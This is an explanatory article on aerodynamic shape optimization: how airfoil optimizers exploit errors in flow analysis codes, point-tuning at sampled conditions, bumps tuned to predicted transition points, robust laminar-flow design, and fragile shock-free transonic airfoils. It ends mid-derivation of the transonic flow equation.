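# How aerodynamic shape optimizers exploit weaknesses in the flow analysis code

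## How an airfoil optimizer works and how its answer can mislead

Aerodynamic shape optimization uses a numerical search to choose the shape of a wing, or of an airfoil (a wing's cross-section), usually to minimize drag for a required lift. An analysis code predicts the lift and drag of a given shape at a given flight condition, and an optimizer changes the shape to lower the predicted drag. The practice dates from the 1970s, when Hicks, Murman and Vanderplaats tried it on airfoils for speeds near the speed of sound. Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, called their results encouraging but noted some unexpected difficulties. He reported that faster computers had not removed these difficulties, and that new surprises arose as optimizers gained more freedom to alter the shape.

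An optimized shape can perform poorly because the code's prediction was inaccurate, or because the prediction was accurate but covered only one of the flight conditions the aircraft has to fly in.

### Drag and where it comes from

Engineers state lift and drag as coefficients, calculated by dividing the force by the wing area and by ½ρV², where ρ is the density of the air and V the speed. Drag coefficients are small, so they are usually given in drag counts, each equal to 0.0001. In *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark*, Lyu, Kenway and Martins computed a drag coefficient of 0.01997, or 199.7 counts, for the wing of a NASA test geometry that resembles a modern airliner. Their optimizer reduced this by 8.5%, or about 17 counts, so an error of a few counts in the flow analysis code would be a sizable fraction of the improvement.

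The Mach number is the flight speed divided by the speed of sound. The Reynolds number is ρVc/μ, where c is the wing's front-to-back length (its chord) and μ is the viscosity of the air. A higher Reynolds number means that friction is weaker compared with the air's momentum, and the value for an aircraft is typically around 30 million. An operating point is one flight condition at which the code evaluates the shape, defined by a Mach number, a lift coefficient and a Reynolds number.

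Friction matters mainly in the boundary layer, the thin layer of slowed air next to the surface. This layer starts out smooth (laminar) and at some point becomes turbulent (transition), which increases friction on the surface. Where the pressure rises along the surface, the slowed air may stop and reverse, and the flow then leaves the surface (separation). A laminar layer that separates may turn turbulent and reattach a little further back, enclosing a pocket of slow air called a laminar separation bubble. At high subsonic speed, the air over the upper surface can exceed the speed of sound. It usually slows down again through a shock, an abrupt rise in pressure that adds drag and can cause separation.

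Bubbles and shocks move when the flight condition changes. Small changes in shape can also move or weaken them, and much of an optimizer's gain comes from making such changes.

### What the codes include

The Navier–Stokes equations describe all of this, but at flight Reynolds numbers the turbulent eddies span too wide a range of sizes for a direct solution in routine design. Practical codes therefore solve something simpler. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Advanced Computational Methods* sets out the hierarchy, in which each simplification removes some physics along with some cost. Peerlings (2019), in *Holistically improving screening decisions under uncertainty in aircraft conceptual design*, sorts the common codes in much the same way. From least to most complete:

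| Flow model | What it can represent | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear potential flow | Lift and pressures in smooth, attached flow | Shocks, friction, separation |
| Full potential flow | The above, plus strong compressibility and weak shocks | Swirling (rotational) flow, friction, separation |
| Euler equations | Shocks and rotational flow | The boundary layer, hence friction and viscous separation |
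| Potential flow or Euler coupled to a boundary layer (XFOIL, MSES) | Friction, transition, small separation bubbles | Large separated regions |
| Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes, or RANS (SU2, ADflow) | Boundary layers, shocks and their interaction, separation | The individual eddies, for which a turbulence model stands in; often transition as well |

XFOIL couples the boundary layer to potential flow, and MSES couples it to the Euler equations. Such coupled codes are accurate enough to be useful for little computing time because efficient wings are smooth and keep the flow attached. Jameson explained in *Essential Elements of Computational Algorithms for Aerodynamic Analysis and Design* (1997) that, for attached flow, an inviscid (frictionless) calculation with a boundary-layer correction can predict lift and drag quite accurately, but that matching the two parts becomes harder once the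 flow separates. By his figures, an inviscid airfoil calculation needed a grid of 160 by 32 cells, and a viscous one needed 512 by 64. For a whole wing, an inviscid calculation needed about 295,000 cells, and a viscous one needed between 5 and 10 million.

The same textbook chapter gives a sensible rule that the best model is the simplest one that captures the dominant physics of the problem. This rule is harder to apply in optimization because the engineer picks the model with the starting shape in mind, and the optimizer then changes the shape, perhaps into one where the omitted physics dominates.

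### The loop

An optimization run starts with a choice of design variables, the numbers the optimizer may change to alter the shape. Drela used sine waves along each surface of the airfoil, and each variable was the height of one wave. The first wave spans the whole surface, the second fits two half-waves into it, and later waves are progressively finer. Lyu and colleagues enclosed their wing in a deformable box and let the optimizer move 720 control points on the box up and down. In both methods, the number of variables determines the size of the smallest feature the optimizer can make.

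Next the code computes the flow. It fits the grid to the new surface and solves a large system of equations, R(U, x) = 0, where x is the list of design variables and U is the state of the air in every grid cell. It then calculates lift and drag from U.

The third step is to compute the gradient, the rate at which drag changes with each variable. The early method, finite differences, changes each variable slightly in turn, solves the flow again, and records the change in drag. With 720 variables, each gradient takes 721 flow solutions. Hicks and Henne used this method in the 1970s to optimize a wing with 11 variables, according to Lyu and colleagues.

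Calculus offers two ways round the expense. If a variable changes, U must change so that R stays at zero, which gives

dU/dx = −(∂R/∂U)⁻¹ ∂R/∂x.

A code that solves the flow by Newton's method has already factored the matrix ∂R/∂U in order to find U. It can reuse the factors, and each extra variable then costs only a cheap back-substitution. This is how MSES works, and Drela could handle hundreds of variables on a modest workstation of the 1990s. The adjoint method reorders the same product. It solves a single linear system for a vector ψ,

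(∂R/∂U)ᵀ ψ = (∂C/∂U)ᵀ,

where C is the computed drag, and then obtains every component of the gradient at once as ∂C/∂x − ψᵀ ∂R/∂x. The cost depends on how many outputs the engineer wants to differentiate (drag, lift, pitching moment) and hardly at all on the number of variables. He, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Robust aerodynamic shape optimization*, put it at about one flow solution per output, and regard adjoint gradients as the only feasible choice for detailed flow codes above roughly 100 variables. With moderate numbers of variables the matter is less settled, and *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions* (2025) argues the case in its title.

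The optimizer then uses the current and earlier gradients to estimate how the drag curves, and changes the variables to reduce drag while respecting the constraints. Lift must be constrained, because a wing can always reduce its drag by lifting less. Engineers usually fix some thicknesses as well, because a wing has to hold a structure. The loop then repeats. Drela stopped it when the drag had converged to within half a count. Lyu and colleagues report that a whole adjoint-based run typically takes about as much computation as a hundred flow simulations.

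### Why the lowest computed drag tends to be too low

Write the drag that the code computes for a shape x as

C(x) = T(x) + e(x),

where T is the true drag and e the error of the code. The optimizer minimizes C, because C is all it has.

An error in the computed drag can mislead the optimizer only if it varies from one shape to another. On their coarsest grid, Lyu and colleagues computed 211.1 drag counts for the starting wing, against an estimated 199.0 on an infinitely fine grid. If every candidate wing had the same excess of about 12 counts, their ranking would not change and the optimizer would still find the best one.

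Let a be the shape with the lowest computed drag and b the shape with the lowest true drag. By definition C(a) ≤ C(b) and T(b) ≤ T(a). Subtract the true drag from the computed drag in each case, and it follows that

e(a) ≤ e(b).

So the code's error favors the winning shape at least as much as it favors the shape that should have won. This holds regardless of the physics, and a better optimizer does not help. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the same short proof for choices in general. It also shows that if the errors average zero for each candidate, the estimate for the chosen candidate is on average too good, or at best unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions.

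Suppose 100 shapes all have a true drag of exactly 200 counts, and the code's errors are independent from shape to shape and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of one count. Such a code is unbiased and, by the standards of the field, very good. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum of n such errors, in standard deviations, as (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. The expected minimum is the same distance below zero. For n = 100 the formula gives 2.5, so the shape with the lowest computed drag is expected to show about 197.5 counts, and the whole improvement is false. This false improvement grows slowly with the number of shapes, from 0.85 counts for three and 1.54 for ten, according to Smith and Winkler's table, to 3.9 for 10,000 by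 the formula.

This bias is largest when the candidate shapes have equal true values. If some shapes really are much better than others, the choice depends more on merit, and the bias is smaller. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) withdrew their published numbers for that situation because of a fault in their simulation, but the direction of the effect stands. Shared errors also shrink the bias, because an error of the same amount in two candidates does not change which one ranks higher.

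That last point is why the random draw is a poor model of a gradient method. A flow code is deterministic, so running it twice on one shape gives the same error, and two nearly identical airfoils normally have nearly identical errors. The optimizer follows the slope of T plus the slope of e, rather than sampling thousands of independent errors and keeping the most favorable one. Without active constraints, it stops where the two slopes cancel, which is generally where changing the shape could still reduce the true drag.

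This can be milder than the lottery or a great deal worse. Suppose a single design variable x, with a true drag of 200 + x² counts and an error of −x. The best shape is x = 0. The optimizer goes to x = ½, where the code predicts 199.75 counts and the truth is 200.25. That is hardly worth a mention. But give the airfoil 40 variables that all behave like this one, with their effects adding up, and the code predicts 190 counts for a shape whose true drag is 210. Each individual error was tiny and smooth. The optimizer collected all of them, and efficient gradients are what make it affordable to collect so many. (The example starts from the true optimum; from a poor starting shape, part of the predicted gain would be real.)

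*Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) describes optimizations that aimed to raise the lift at which buffet, a violent unsteadiness of the flow, begins. In several cases, buffet began at a lower lift than the model had predicted for the optimized design.

### Point-tuning and model exploitation

So far the operating point has stayed fixed. An aircraft burns fuel and changes speed and height, so the designer really wants a low average W of the true drag over a range of conditions. The optimizer in its simplest form minimizes the computed drag C₁ at one of them. With T₁ for the true drag there, the gap between the two is

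W − C₁ = (W − T₁) + (T₁ − C₁).

The first bracket is about the question put to the optimizer, and the second is about the code.

Point-tuning is an improvement at the sampled operating points that shrinks or reverses between and beyond them. It increases the first bracket and can happen even with a perfect flow analysis code. Drela's one-point airfoils had lower drag at the sampled lift coefficient and higher drag on either side. He blamed the formulation, because the optimizer had returned the "demonstrably correct answer" to the problem he had posed.

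Model exploitation is a predicted improvement that comes from an error in the analysis code and disappears under a better analysis. In this case, the second bracket grows. Lyu and colleagues saw it in wings optimized with the Euler equations. The pressure on these wings rises so sharply near the trailing edge that real air would separate there. *ShapeBench* (2026) reports a cruder case with a surrogate, a fast approximation fitted to the results of a slower code. Maximizing the surrogate's lift-to-drag ratio without constraints produced meaningless shapes with predicted ratios of 400 to 700. *NeuralFoil* (2025), which introduced that surrogate, calls the problem "model error exploitation" and "adversarial optimization".

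The two faults require different tests. An engineer can find point-tuning by running the finished shape through the same code at conditions the optimizer never sampled. This sweep may miss model exploitation, because if the code's results for a shape are wrong at one Mach number, they may be just as wrong at the next. Detecting model exploitation requires either a wind tunnel test or re-analysis, which means evaluating the finished design with a different or more accurate method than the one that produced it.

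The remedies differ for the same reason. Adding operating points to the objective narrows the first bracket but doesn't remove an error common to all of those points. A better code narrows the second bracket, but the optimizer will then find a shape that really does perform very well at one condition and poorly at nearby ones. An engineer who mistakes one fault for the other can spend a large computing budget without improving the wing.

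A single feature can be tuned too narrowly to the sampled conditions and also depend on an inaccurate prediction. Drela's optimizer added a bump where the code predicted that the separated laminar layer would turn turbulent. That location moves with the lift coefficient, so the bump helps only near the sampled condition, even if the prediction is exact. If the prediction is off by more than the width of the bump, the airfoil loses the benefit at the sampled condition too.

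## Surface bumps tuned to the predicted transition point

Drela's bump came from an attempt to optimize one of his own airfoils, the DAE-11. He designed it in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft, partly by editing the shape directly and partly with an inverse method, in which the designer specifies the pressures along the surface and a code finds the shape that produces them. Flight tests had partly confirmed the performance of the earlier airfoils that the DAE-11 replaced. The optimizer therefore started from a shape that an expert had already refined for the same goal, minimizing drag at the design lift coefficient.

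### One sampled lift coefficient

Drela connected MSES to an optimizer and minimized drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25, while constraining the pitching moment and a few thicknesses and angles. He repeated the run with 5, 10, 20 and 40 design variables. One of the finer sine waves, with 20 half-waves along a surface, can make a feature about 5% as long as the surface.

The computed drag fell as Drela added variables, then leveled off as their number approached 40. The shape settled too, and he took this to mean that the optimizer had found the true solution to the problem as posed, at least locally.

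An apparent misprint makes the size of the gain slightly unclear. The text reports a 13% reduction in drag coefficient, from 0.0994 for the DAE-11 to 0.0836 for the optimized airfoil. But the axis of the accompanying plot runs from 0.0080 to 0.0100, so the real values must be ten times smaller, about 99 and 84 counts. The printed values also differ by 16%, not 13%. A starting value near 96 counts would give 13%, so one digit may be wrong as well. Either way, the predicted gain is 12 to 16 counts, a large improvement on an airfoil designed for this very purpose.

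Drela then computed the whole drag polar, the curve of drag against lift, for each optimized airfoil. Adding variables improved the optimizer's score but made the airfoils worse in practice, because the drag reduction covered an ever narrower range of lift coefficients. The polar developed a sharp cusp at a lift coefficient of 1.25, and the useful range shrank almost to nothing.

### How the bump works

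Over a laminar separation bubble, the separated layer continues downstream as a free shear layer, a thin sheet between the moving air outside and the nearly stagnant air underneath. When this sheet turns turbulent, its eddies mix the stagnant air into the stream. This mixing uses up energy, which increases the aircraft's drag.

The optimizer raised the surface to fill the pocket. In the velocity profiles that MSES computed, each bump lies mostly under the shear layer and just touches it where the layer is turning turbulent. The layer can therefore reattach there without stirring up much stagnant air.

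This works only if the boundary layer turns turbulent at the bump. At lower lift, the layer is still laminar when it reaches the bump, where it separates and forms a larger bubble than on the DAE-11, with more drag. At higher lift, the transition point moves forward, ahead of the bump, much faster than on a smooth airfoil. More of the surface then has turbulent friction, the boundary layer thickens behind the transition point, and the airfoil soon stalls.

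### Two and six sampled lift coefficients

Drela tried to fix the problem by sampling more of the polar. He replaced the single drag value with a weighted average of the drag at two lift coefficients, and later at six.

| Sampled lift coefficients | Relative weights | Free variables before the average drag leveled off | Resulting airfoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | about 40 | One bump, with a cusp in the polar |
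| 1.0, 1.5 | 1, 2 | about 60 | Two bumps, with a dip in drag at each sampled value |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | about 90 | Six bumps, with shallower dips |

The optimizer put a bump at the bubble's position for every sampled lift coefficient. At lift coefficients between the sampled values, the shear layer comes down between two bumps instead of on one, so it has to reattach by mixing, which increases the drag. The polar is therefore scalloped, with the drag lowest at the sampled values.

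The two-point airfoil was still worse than the DAE-11 in practice, though by less than the one-point airfoil. The six-point airfoil did a little better than the DAE-11 over the lower part of the polar. Away from the bumps, the three optimized airfoils were converging on a common shape, and Drela thought that denser sampling would probably remove the bumps and leave that shape. It would have been awkward to build, however. It had a strongly curved trailing edge, a hollow in the upper surface near 70% of the chord and changes of curvature on the lower surface, none of which suited the construction methods of human-powered aircraft.

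Drela called the six-point solution "rather silly" and doubted that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have foreseen it. It makes sense in hindsight, because the optimizer worked on the smallest flow feature that significantly affected drag, which here was the bubble.

### How the code decides where transition happens

The position of every bump depends on where MSES predicts transition. Like XFOIL, MSES uses the e^N method, which estimates how much a small disturbance has grown by the time it reaches each point on the surface, rather than computing how turbulent eddies form. In *The eN method for transition prediction*, van Ingen (2008) recounts that he published a first version in 1956, when A. M. O. Smith and Gamberoni independently presented essentially the same method.

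The method imagines a weak wave traveling through the laminar layer. At distance x along the surface and time t, the wave varies as

exp(i(αx − ωt)),

where ω is its frequency and α = α_r + iα_i is a complex number. The imaginary part of α controls growth, since the amplitude changes as exp(−α_i x) and so increases wherever α_i is negative. Linear stability theory supplies α_i from the velocity profile of the boundary layer, its Reynolds number and the frequency. Design codes usually look the values up in a precomputed table or fit.

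If a wave has amplitude a₀ where it first becomes unstable, at x₀, its total growth is

n(x, ω) = ln(a/a₀) = ∫ −α_i dx, taken from x₀ to x.

The code takes the largest n over all frequencies at each x and calls it N. It places transition where N reaches a threshold supplied by the user. (Engineers use the letter N for the threshold too, as the rest of this section does.)

A common threshold is N = 9, which means that the most amplified wave has grown by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100. By van Ingen's rough figures, a disturbance starts at about 0.001% of the stream speed. It reaches 1 to 1.5% at N of about 7, where linear theory stops being valid, and turbulent spots appear at 12 to 20%, for N between 9.4 and 9.9. Linear theory covers most of the growth, which helps explain why a linear method can predict the location of transition, which is nonlinear.

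But the method predicts only the ratio a/a₀. The initial amplitude a₀ depends on turbulence in the air, noise, vibration and how these enter the boundary layer. The method computes none of these, so the threshold value of N has to account for them all. In calm air the waves start smaller and must grow more before they break down, so the threshold should be higher.

L. M. Mack fitted a simple relation between the two in the 1970s:

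N = −8.43 − 2.4 ln T.

T is the turbulence level, the typical fluctuation in speed as a fraction of the mean speed. N is 9.0 for T = 0.0007 (0.07%) and 6.5 for T = 0.002 (0.2%). Each doubling of T lowers N by 2.4 ln 2, or about 1.7.

The user guide of XFOIL lists typical thresholds for different surroundings. Mack's relation, solved for T, gives the turbulence level that each of them implies:

| Surroundings | Typical N | Implied turbulence level |
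|---|---|---|
| Sailplane | 12–14 | 0.020–0.009% |
| Motor glider | 11–13 | 0.030–0.013% |
| Clean wind tunnel | 10–12 | 0.046–0.020% |
| Average wind tunnel | 9 | 0.07% |
| Dirty wind tunnel | 4–8 | 0.56–0.11% |

The values in the right-hand column are uncertain. The relation behind them is based on flat-plate experiments, and the measurements scatter widely at turbulence levels below about 0.1%, which includes every row except the last, because sound rather than turbulence may then trigger transition. The frequency of the disturbances also matters. Researchers at Delft once tried to shorten a laminar separation bubble by adding turbulence with a grid, but this had very little effect. Van Ingen explains that the grid had apparently added turbulence in the wrong frequency band.

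N also depends on the code. From the same flat-plate experiment, van Ingen obtained thresholds for the beginning and end of transition of 7.8 and 10 in 1956, 9.2 and 11.2 in 1965, and 8.2 and 10.3 with his later tables. He therefore insists that users recalibrate N whenever any part of the method changes. The values in use at Delft included 15 for gliders, just above XFOIL's range.

RANS codes still require this choice. Turbulence Modeling Resource's *The AFT 3-equation Transitional Model* specifies a transition model for such codes that uses Mack's relation to calculate the threshold from an input turbulence level. It adds a limiter proposed by Drela because the unmodified formula gives a negative N once the turbulence exceeds about 3%.

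### How much of the blame belongs to the code

Drela was right to blame the problem statement for the bumps. The fault appeared in MSES itself as soon as he computed the polar, so this is a case of point-tuning.

Still, the optimizer's answer was correct only for the threshold N used in the run. N varies in the real atmosphere, and a change in N moves the transition point even if the lift stays the same. Drela's account of the bump implies that in calmer air than the code assumed, the boundary layer would still be laminar at the bump and would separate there, as it does at lower lift. In rougher air, transition would occur ahead of the bump, as it does at higher lift. The cusp in the polar would presumably move to a different lift coefficient, and an aircraft flying at 1.25 would have more drag.

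It is harder to say how far the transition point would move. In van Ingen's calibrations, N differs by about two units between the beginning and end of transition, and on the flat plate the end was about 40% farther from the leading edge than the beginning. Airfoils are less sensitive because N usually climbs steeply just ahead of transition, so the same two units typically cover only a few percent of the chord. The movement should be smaller still in a separation bubble, since waves grow fastest in a boundary layer that has separated or is about to. But the bumps are also narrow, and the sailplane values differ from N = 9 by three to five units, so a wrong threshold could plausibly move transition by about the width of a bump. This estimate can't be firmer because the text of Drela's paper gives neither N nor the Reynolds number for the DAE-11 runs and reports no runs at other thresholds.

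If N is treated as part of the operating point, the six-point airfoil samples six values of lift but only one value of N. Its many bumps offer some protection when N changes, since a bubble that misses one bump may land on another, and the dips in the polar would shift sideways without disappearing. Sampling lift very densely would produce a smooth airfoil with no bumps to misalign. Dense sampling in lift would therefore also remove much of the tuning in N, even if the optimizer never varies N.

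The growth calculation can also be wrong, and no choice of N makes it exact. MSES and XFOIL use the envelope method, which tracks the largest growth directly instead of following each frequency separately. This shortcut agrees with the full method only if the shape factor H, a number that describes the form of the velocity profile, is constant along the surface. The XFOIL guide says that the difference is typically within the uncertainty in choosing N, but mh-aerotools' *Numerical Methods* describes the errors as "quite large" in some cases. The sailplane designer Boermans and his group at Delft replaced the envelope method in their copy of XFOIL with versions of their own. A row of bumps makes the pressure, and with it H, rise and fall repeatedly, so the optimizer had chosen the kind of shape for which the envelope method is least justified.

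With a suitable threshold, the e^N method can locate transition well even in separated flow and on imperfect surfaces. Using N = 12.5, it agreed very well with measurements of the laminar part of the separation bubble on a Wortmann sailplane airfoil over a range of Reynolds numbers. It also reproduced the shift in transition on a glider's tailplane that manufacturing had left wavy. But these tests don't show whether the last dozen counts of drag reduction on a surface shaped around the prediction are real.

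An engineer can at least rerun the finished airfoil with the transition threshold N set to 7, 9 and 12, which takes no more computation than three points of a polar. If the gain collapses, the shape depends on a disturbance level that the designer cannot control. Even if the gain holds, the envelope method may still be wrong, and checking that requires a different transition method or an experiment.

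### Optimizing with an uncertain transition point

Some designers build this check into the optimization. They work mostly on natural laminar flow airfoils, which are shaped to keep the boundary layer laminar over a long stretch of the surface and so reduce friction. Early transition can worsen the performance of these airfoils even more than that of the DAE-11.

In *Laminar Airfoil Design Under Uncertainties Using the DLR γ Transition Model* (2023), Parekh, Bekemeyer and colleagues redesigned the RAE 2822, a standard test airfoil, for an airliner-like condition: Mach 0.78, a lift coefficient of 0.7, a Reynolds number of 23 million and a wing swept back by 27 degrees. They used ten design variables and a minimum thickness of 11% of the chord. Their RANS code predicted transition with either an e^N calculation or the γ model, which solves an extra equation for how turbulent the flow is at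 each point. Their e^N method has two thresholds because sideways flow inside the boundary layer of a swept wing produces another type of wave, called crossflow.

They began with an ordinary optimization at fixed thresholds of 11.5 for the usual waves and 8.5 for crossflow. The optimized airfoil stayed laminar to 45% of the chord, almost up to the shock, and had 22% less drag than the RAE 2822. With the γ model the figures were 42% and 19%.

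They then varied the air conditions by drawing the main threshold uniformly from 5 to 14, which by Mack's relation covers turbulence levels from about 0.4% down to 0.009%, and the crossflow threshold from 4 to 11. The transition point on the optimized airfoil now varied between 10% and 45% of the chord. Over a considerable part of the range, the flow was turbulent almost from the nose. The airfoil also had a much stronger shock than the RAE 2822, so in bad conditions it had drag from both the shock and turbulent friction.

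For the robust version, the optimizer minimized the average drag over the uncertain thresholds. Transition stayed between 30% and 55% of the chord with the e^N method, and between 43% and 52% with the γ model. The transition point moved gradually as conditions changed, and the shock was weaker. Average drag was roughly 45% lower than for the airfoil optimized at fixed thresholds. When Parekh and colleagues also made Mach number and lift uncertain, the average and spread of the drag rose slightly, and the shock's position and strength varied considerably more.

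The 45% figure compares the robust airfoil with one that failed badly under the chosen conditions, not with the RAE 2822, and its size depends on treating every threshold from 5 to 14 as equally likely. The two transition methods placed transition within 2% of each other, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems. The γ model uses a criterion calibrated on linear stability calculations, so the methods share much of their physics, and an error in that shared physics would affect both.

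Robust optimization also takes far more computation. The method ran six flow calculations per uncertain quantity on each candidate shape, and a surrogate estimated the rest. With four uncertain quantities and 120 candidates, that made nearly 2,900 calculations, compared with 120 for the ordinary optimization. One e^N calculation took about 45 minutes on 128 processors. According to Parekh and colleagues, Hollom and Qin had treated N as uncertain in 2017 using XFOIL, which needs much less computation, and most earlier work of this kind had relied on simpler codes like it, which left out crossflow.

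Others have varied the flight condition but not the properties of the air. Zhao, Gao and Huang (2014), in *Robust design of natural laminar flow supercritical airfoil by multi-objective evolution method*, started from a NASA airfoil at a Reynolds number of 10 million and let the Mach number vary between 0.72 and 0.78. (They describe the distribution as uniform in one place and normal in another.) Their optimizer searched for the best compromises between low average drag and low variance in drag. At one extreme, an airfoil equivalent to a single-point design had the latest transition of all, but its drag rose abruptly beyond the design Mach number, and at 0.78 the shock was strong enough to separate the boundary layer. At the other extreme, drag changed smoothly but was higher on average. An intermediate airfoil had less drag than the original over the whole range because it traded some laminar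 flow on the upper surface for a weaker shock.

The single-point airfoil had low average drag despite its sudden rise, so an objective based only on the average might well have picked it. Including the variance counted against it. Zhao and colleagues held the turbulence level at 0.2% throughout, which corresponds to an N of about 6.5, so their airfoils are robust to changes in speed for one assumed state of the air. *Robust design of NLF airfoils* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2013) has the same limitation. It varies lift and Mach number for NASA's NLF-0115 and reports that the new airfoil kept its laminar flow and had a wider range of low drag.

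### Wind-tunnel evidence

All of these gains are computed. Li and colleagues compared their transition model with wind-tunnel data, but for a different airfoil, the NLF-0416. Zhao and colleagues did the same with another airfoil and found drag errors below 9% at Mach numbers under 0.7. They left wind-tunnel tests of their own designs to future work. Parekh and colleagues tested their robust airfoil only by computation.

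Wind-tunnel results are easier to find for laminar airfoils that a person designed with the help of a code. In *Low Reynolds Number Airfoil Design*, Selig (2003) used an inverse method for design and XFOIL for analysis, and supported both with wind-tunnel experiments at the University of Illinois. Boermans, whose airfoils are used on many high-performance gliders, made extensive tunnel measurements and evaluated many flight tests, and he chooses N for each airfoil from measurements where he can. These successes support using the codes on smooth shapes that an experienced designer would accept, but they are little evidence that the codes are accurate for a surface with six bumps.

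Even a wind tunnel test of the bumpy airfoil could mislead, because the air in a tunnel can be more disturbed than the air in flight. According to XFOIL's figures, an average tunnel corresponds to N = 9 and a sailplane in flight to 12 or more. A bump placed for N = 9 might perform exactly as predicted in the tunnel, but in free flight the boundary layer might still be laminar when it reaches the bump.

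## Shock-free airfoils that work at one Mach number

At low speed, Drela's optimizer shaped the surface around a separation bubble. Near the speed of sound, the shock causes more drag than a bubble does, and the shock moves with the Mach number much as the bubble moves with lift.

### Supersonic pockets and wave drag

Air speeds up as it passes over the curved upper surface of a wing. At the critical Mach number, the fastest of this air reaches the speed of sound. *A Continuation-Multilevel Monte Carlo Evolutionary Algorithm for Robust Aerodynamic Shape Design* (Pisaroni, Nobile and Leyland, 2018) puts this number at around 0.72. Above it, a pocket of supersonic air forms on the surface and usually ends in a shock. As the aircraft flies faster, the pocket grows and the shock typically strengthens and moves back.

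A shock turns some of the energy of the flow into heat, and the aircraft pays for this as wave drag. The pressure jump also thickens the boundary layer, which adds viscous drag. Poole, Allen and Rendall (2017), in *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, use an old approximation for the wave drag called Lock's fourth-power rule. If M is the flight Mach number and Mc the critical one, the drag per unit height of the shock grows as the cube of M − Mc, and the height grows in proportion to M − Mc. The wave drag coefficient is therefore

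C_Dw = k(M − Mc)⁴,

where k is a constant for the airfoil. Doubling the excess over the critical Mach number multiplies the wave drag by 16. The rule is rough. When Poole and colleagues used it to estimate the Mach number at which a simple airfoil would give the longest range, it gave 0.75, while a flow code gave 0.65. But it does explain why drag stays low for a while and then climbs so steeply. Engineers call the climb the drag rise, and the speed at which it becomes steep the drag-divergence Mach number.

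Drag creep is an increase in drag at Mach numbers below the design value. It is usually smaller than the drag rise, but it still adds drag when an aircraft flies a little slower than planned.

An airfoil can avoid the shock if its surface slows the supersonic air gradually. In two-dimensional flow without friction, such an airfoil has no drag. An inviscid code should therefore compute zero drag for every shock-free airfoil, even if some of them perform badly at other speeds.

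### NASA's first optimized airfoils

In *An Assessment of Airfoil Design by Numerical Optimization* (1974), Hicks, Murman and Vanderplaats used a code that solves the transonic small-disturbance equation, a simplified form of potential flow for thin airfoils. The code did not model the boundary layer, and the airfoils were symmetric and produced no lift. The optimizer varied the four or seven coefficients of a polynomial for the airfoil's thickness. Most runs took 50 to 150 flow calculations, or one to three minutes on a CDC 7600, a supercomputer of the period.

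At Mach 0.8, with only a loose limit on the volume, the optimizer made the airfoil thinner until the wave drag vanished. With a tighter limit, it reshaped the airfoil instead, but a shock remained. Hicks and colleagues then also required a thickness of at least 12.5% of the chord at one station. The wave drag fell from 83 counts to about 2, the shock almost disappeared, and the airfoil had more volume than the original.

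That was odd, because an extra constraint can never improve a true optimum. The run without it must have stopped too early, and Hicks and colleagues suspected that the drag either barely changed with the variables or had many local minima. Other runs supported this suspicion. At Mach 1.3, two different starting shapes led to very different airfoils with almost the same drag.

They then computed the shock-free airfoil's drag at other speeds. It rose slowly from about Mach 0.76 and rapidly above the design Mach number of 0.80. So they added an off-design condition that required the drag at Mach 0.81 to be less than 15 counts above the drag at Mach 0.80. The new airfoil met this condition. It had a weak shock at Mach 0.80, but its computed drag there was identical to that of the shock-free airfoil, so eliminating the shock had made the airfoil worse at higher speed with no computed benefit at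 the design speed.

Hicks and colleagues also checked the code in two ways. Refining the grid left the drag unchanged. Re-analysis with the more complete full potential equation agreed well on most of the pressures but showed a weak shock near 65% of the chord. The airfoil was therefore fully shock-free only in the code used to design it, a mild case of model exploitation in addition to the tuning to one Mach number.

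Hicks, Vanderplaats and colleagues moved to the full potential equation and to lifting airfoils in their next study, *Airfoil Section Drag Reduction at Transonic Speeds by Numerical Optimization* (1975). They changed only the upper surface of existing airfoils, using four variables. Shock-free shapes were hard to reach with so few variables, but the group did not consider this a serious limitation, because such shapes often perform worse away from the design condition than airfoils with a weak shock. In their first example, the wave drag at Mach 0.7 fell to about a quarter of its original value and the drag-divergence Mach number rose by about 0.04, with no penalty at lower speeds. Using so few variables had apparently kept the airfoil from being tuned to the design condition alone. The group still wanted more flexible shape functions, as long as these did not make the surface wavy.

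Hicks and Vanderplaats (1977), in *Application of Numerical Optimization to the Design of Supercritical Airfoils without Drag-Creep*, introduced such functions and dealt with drag creep directly. They minimized drag at the design Mach number while capping it at a second Mach number. This doubled the computing time, which they considered worthwhile. (Drela's reference list gives the paper's number as SAE 760477. That number belongs to the group's 1976 paper on drag reduction, as Hicks and Vanderplaats list it, and the 1977 paper is SAE 770440.)

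Johnson and Hicks (1979), in *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils*, compared one-point and two-point designs and presented measurements from a NASA Ames wind tunnel. *Analysis of a theoretically optimized transonic airfoil* describes another tunnel test, in which a change to the leading edge worked as expected, but an upper surface optimized with an inviscid full-potential code did not produce all of the predicted improvement.

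### Morawetz's theorem

By 1974, mathematicians already had reason to expect shock-free airfoils to be fragile. From the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists including G. I. Taylor and Adolf Busemann had argued about whether transonic flow past an airfoil must contain a shock, and whether an airfoil could avoid one over a range of speeds. Cathleen Morawetz settled the debate in a series of papers in the 1950s.

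*Morawetz's Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Transonic Flows, Shock Waves* (Chen, 2023) describes a result for symmetric airfoils with a shock-free transonic potential flow, meaning one whose velocity varies continuously. If the flight speed stays fixed, no continuous flow exists after an arbitrary change to the shape along an arc of the surface that lies inside the supersonic pocket and contains the point of highest speed. Mathematicians have extended the result to asymmetric airfoils, and to a fixed airfoil at a slightly different flight speed.

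The reason lies in the equation for the flow. With u and v for the two components of velocity, c for the local speed of sound and φ for the velocity potential (whose slopes are u and v), it reads

(c² − u²)φ_xx − 2uv φ_xy + (c² − v²)φ_yy = 0.

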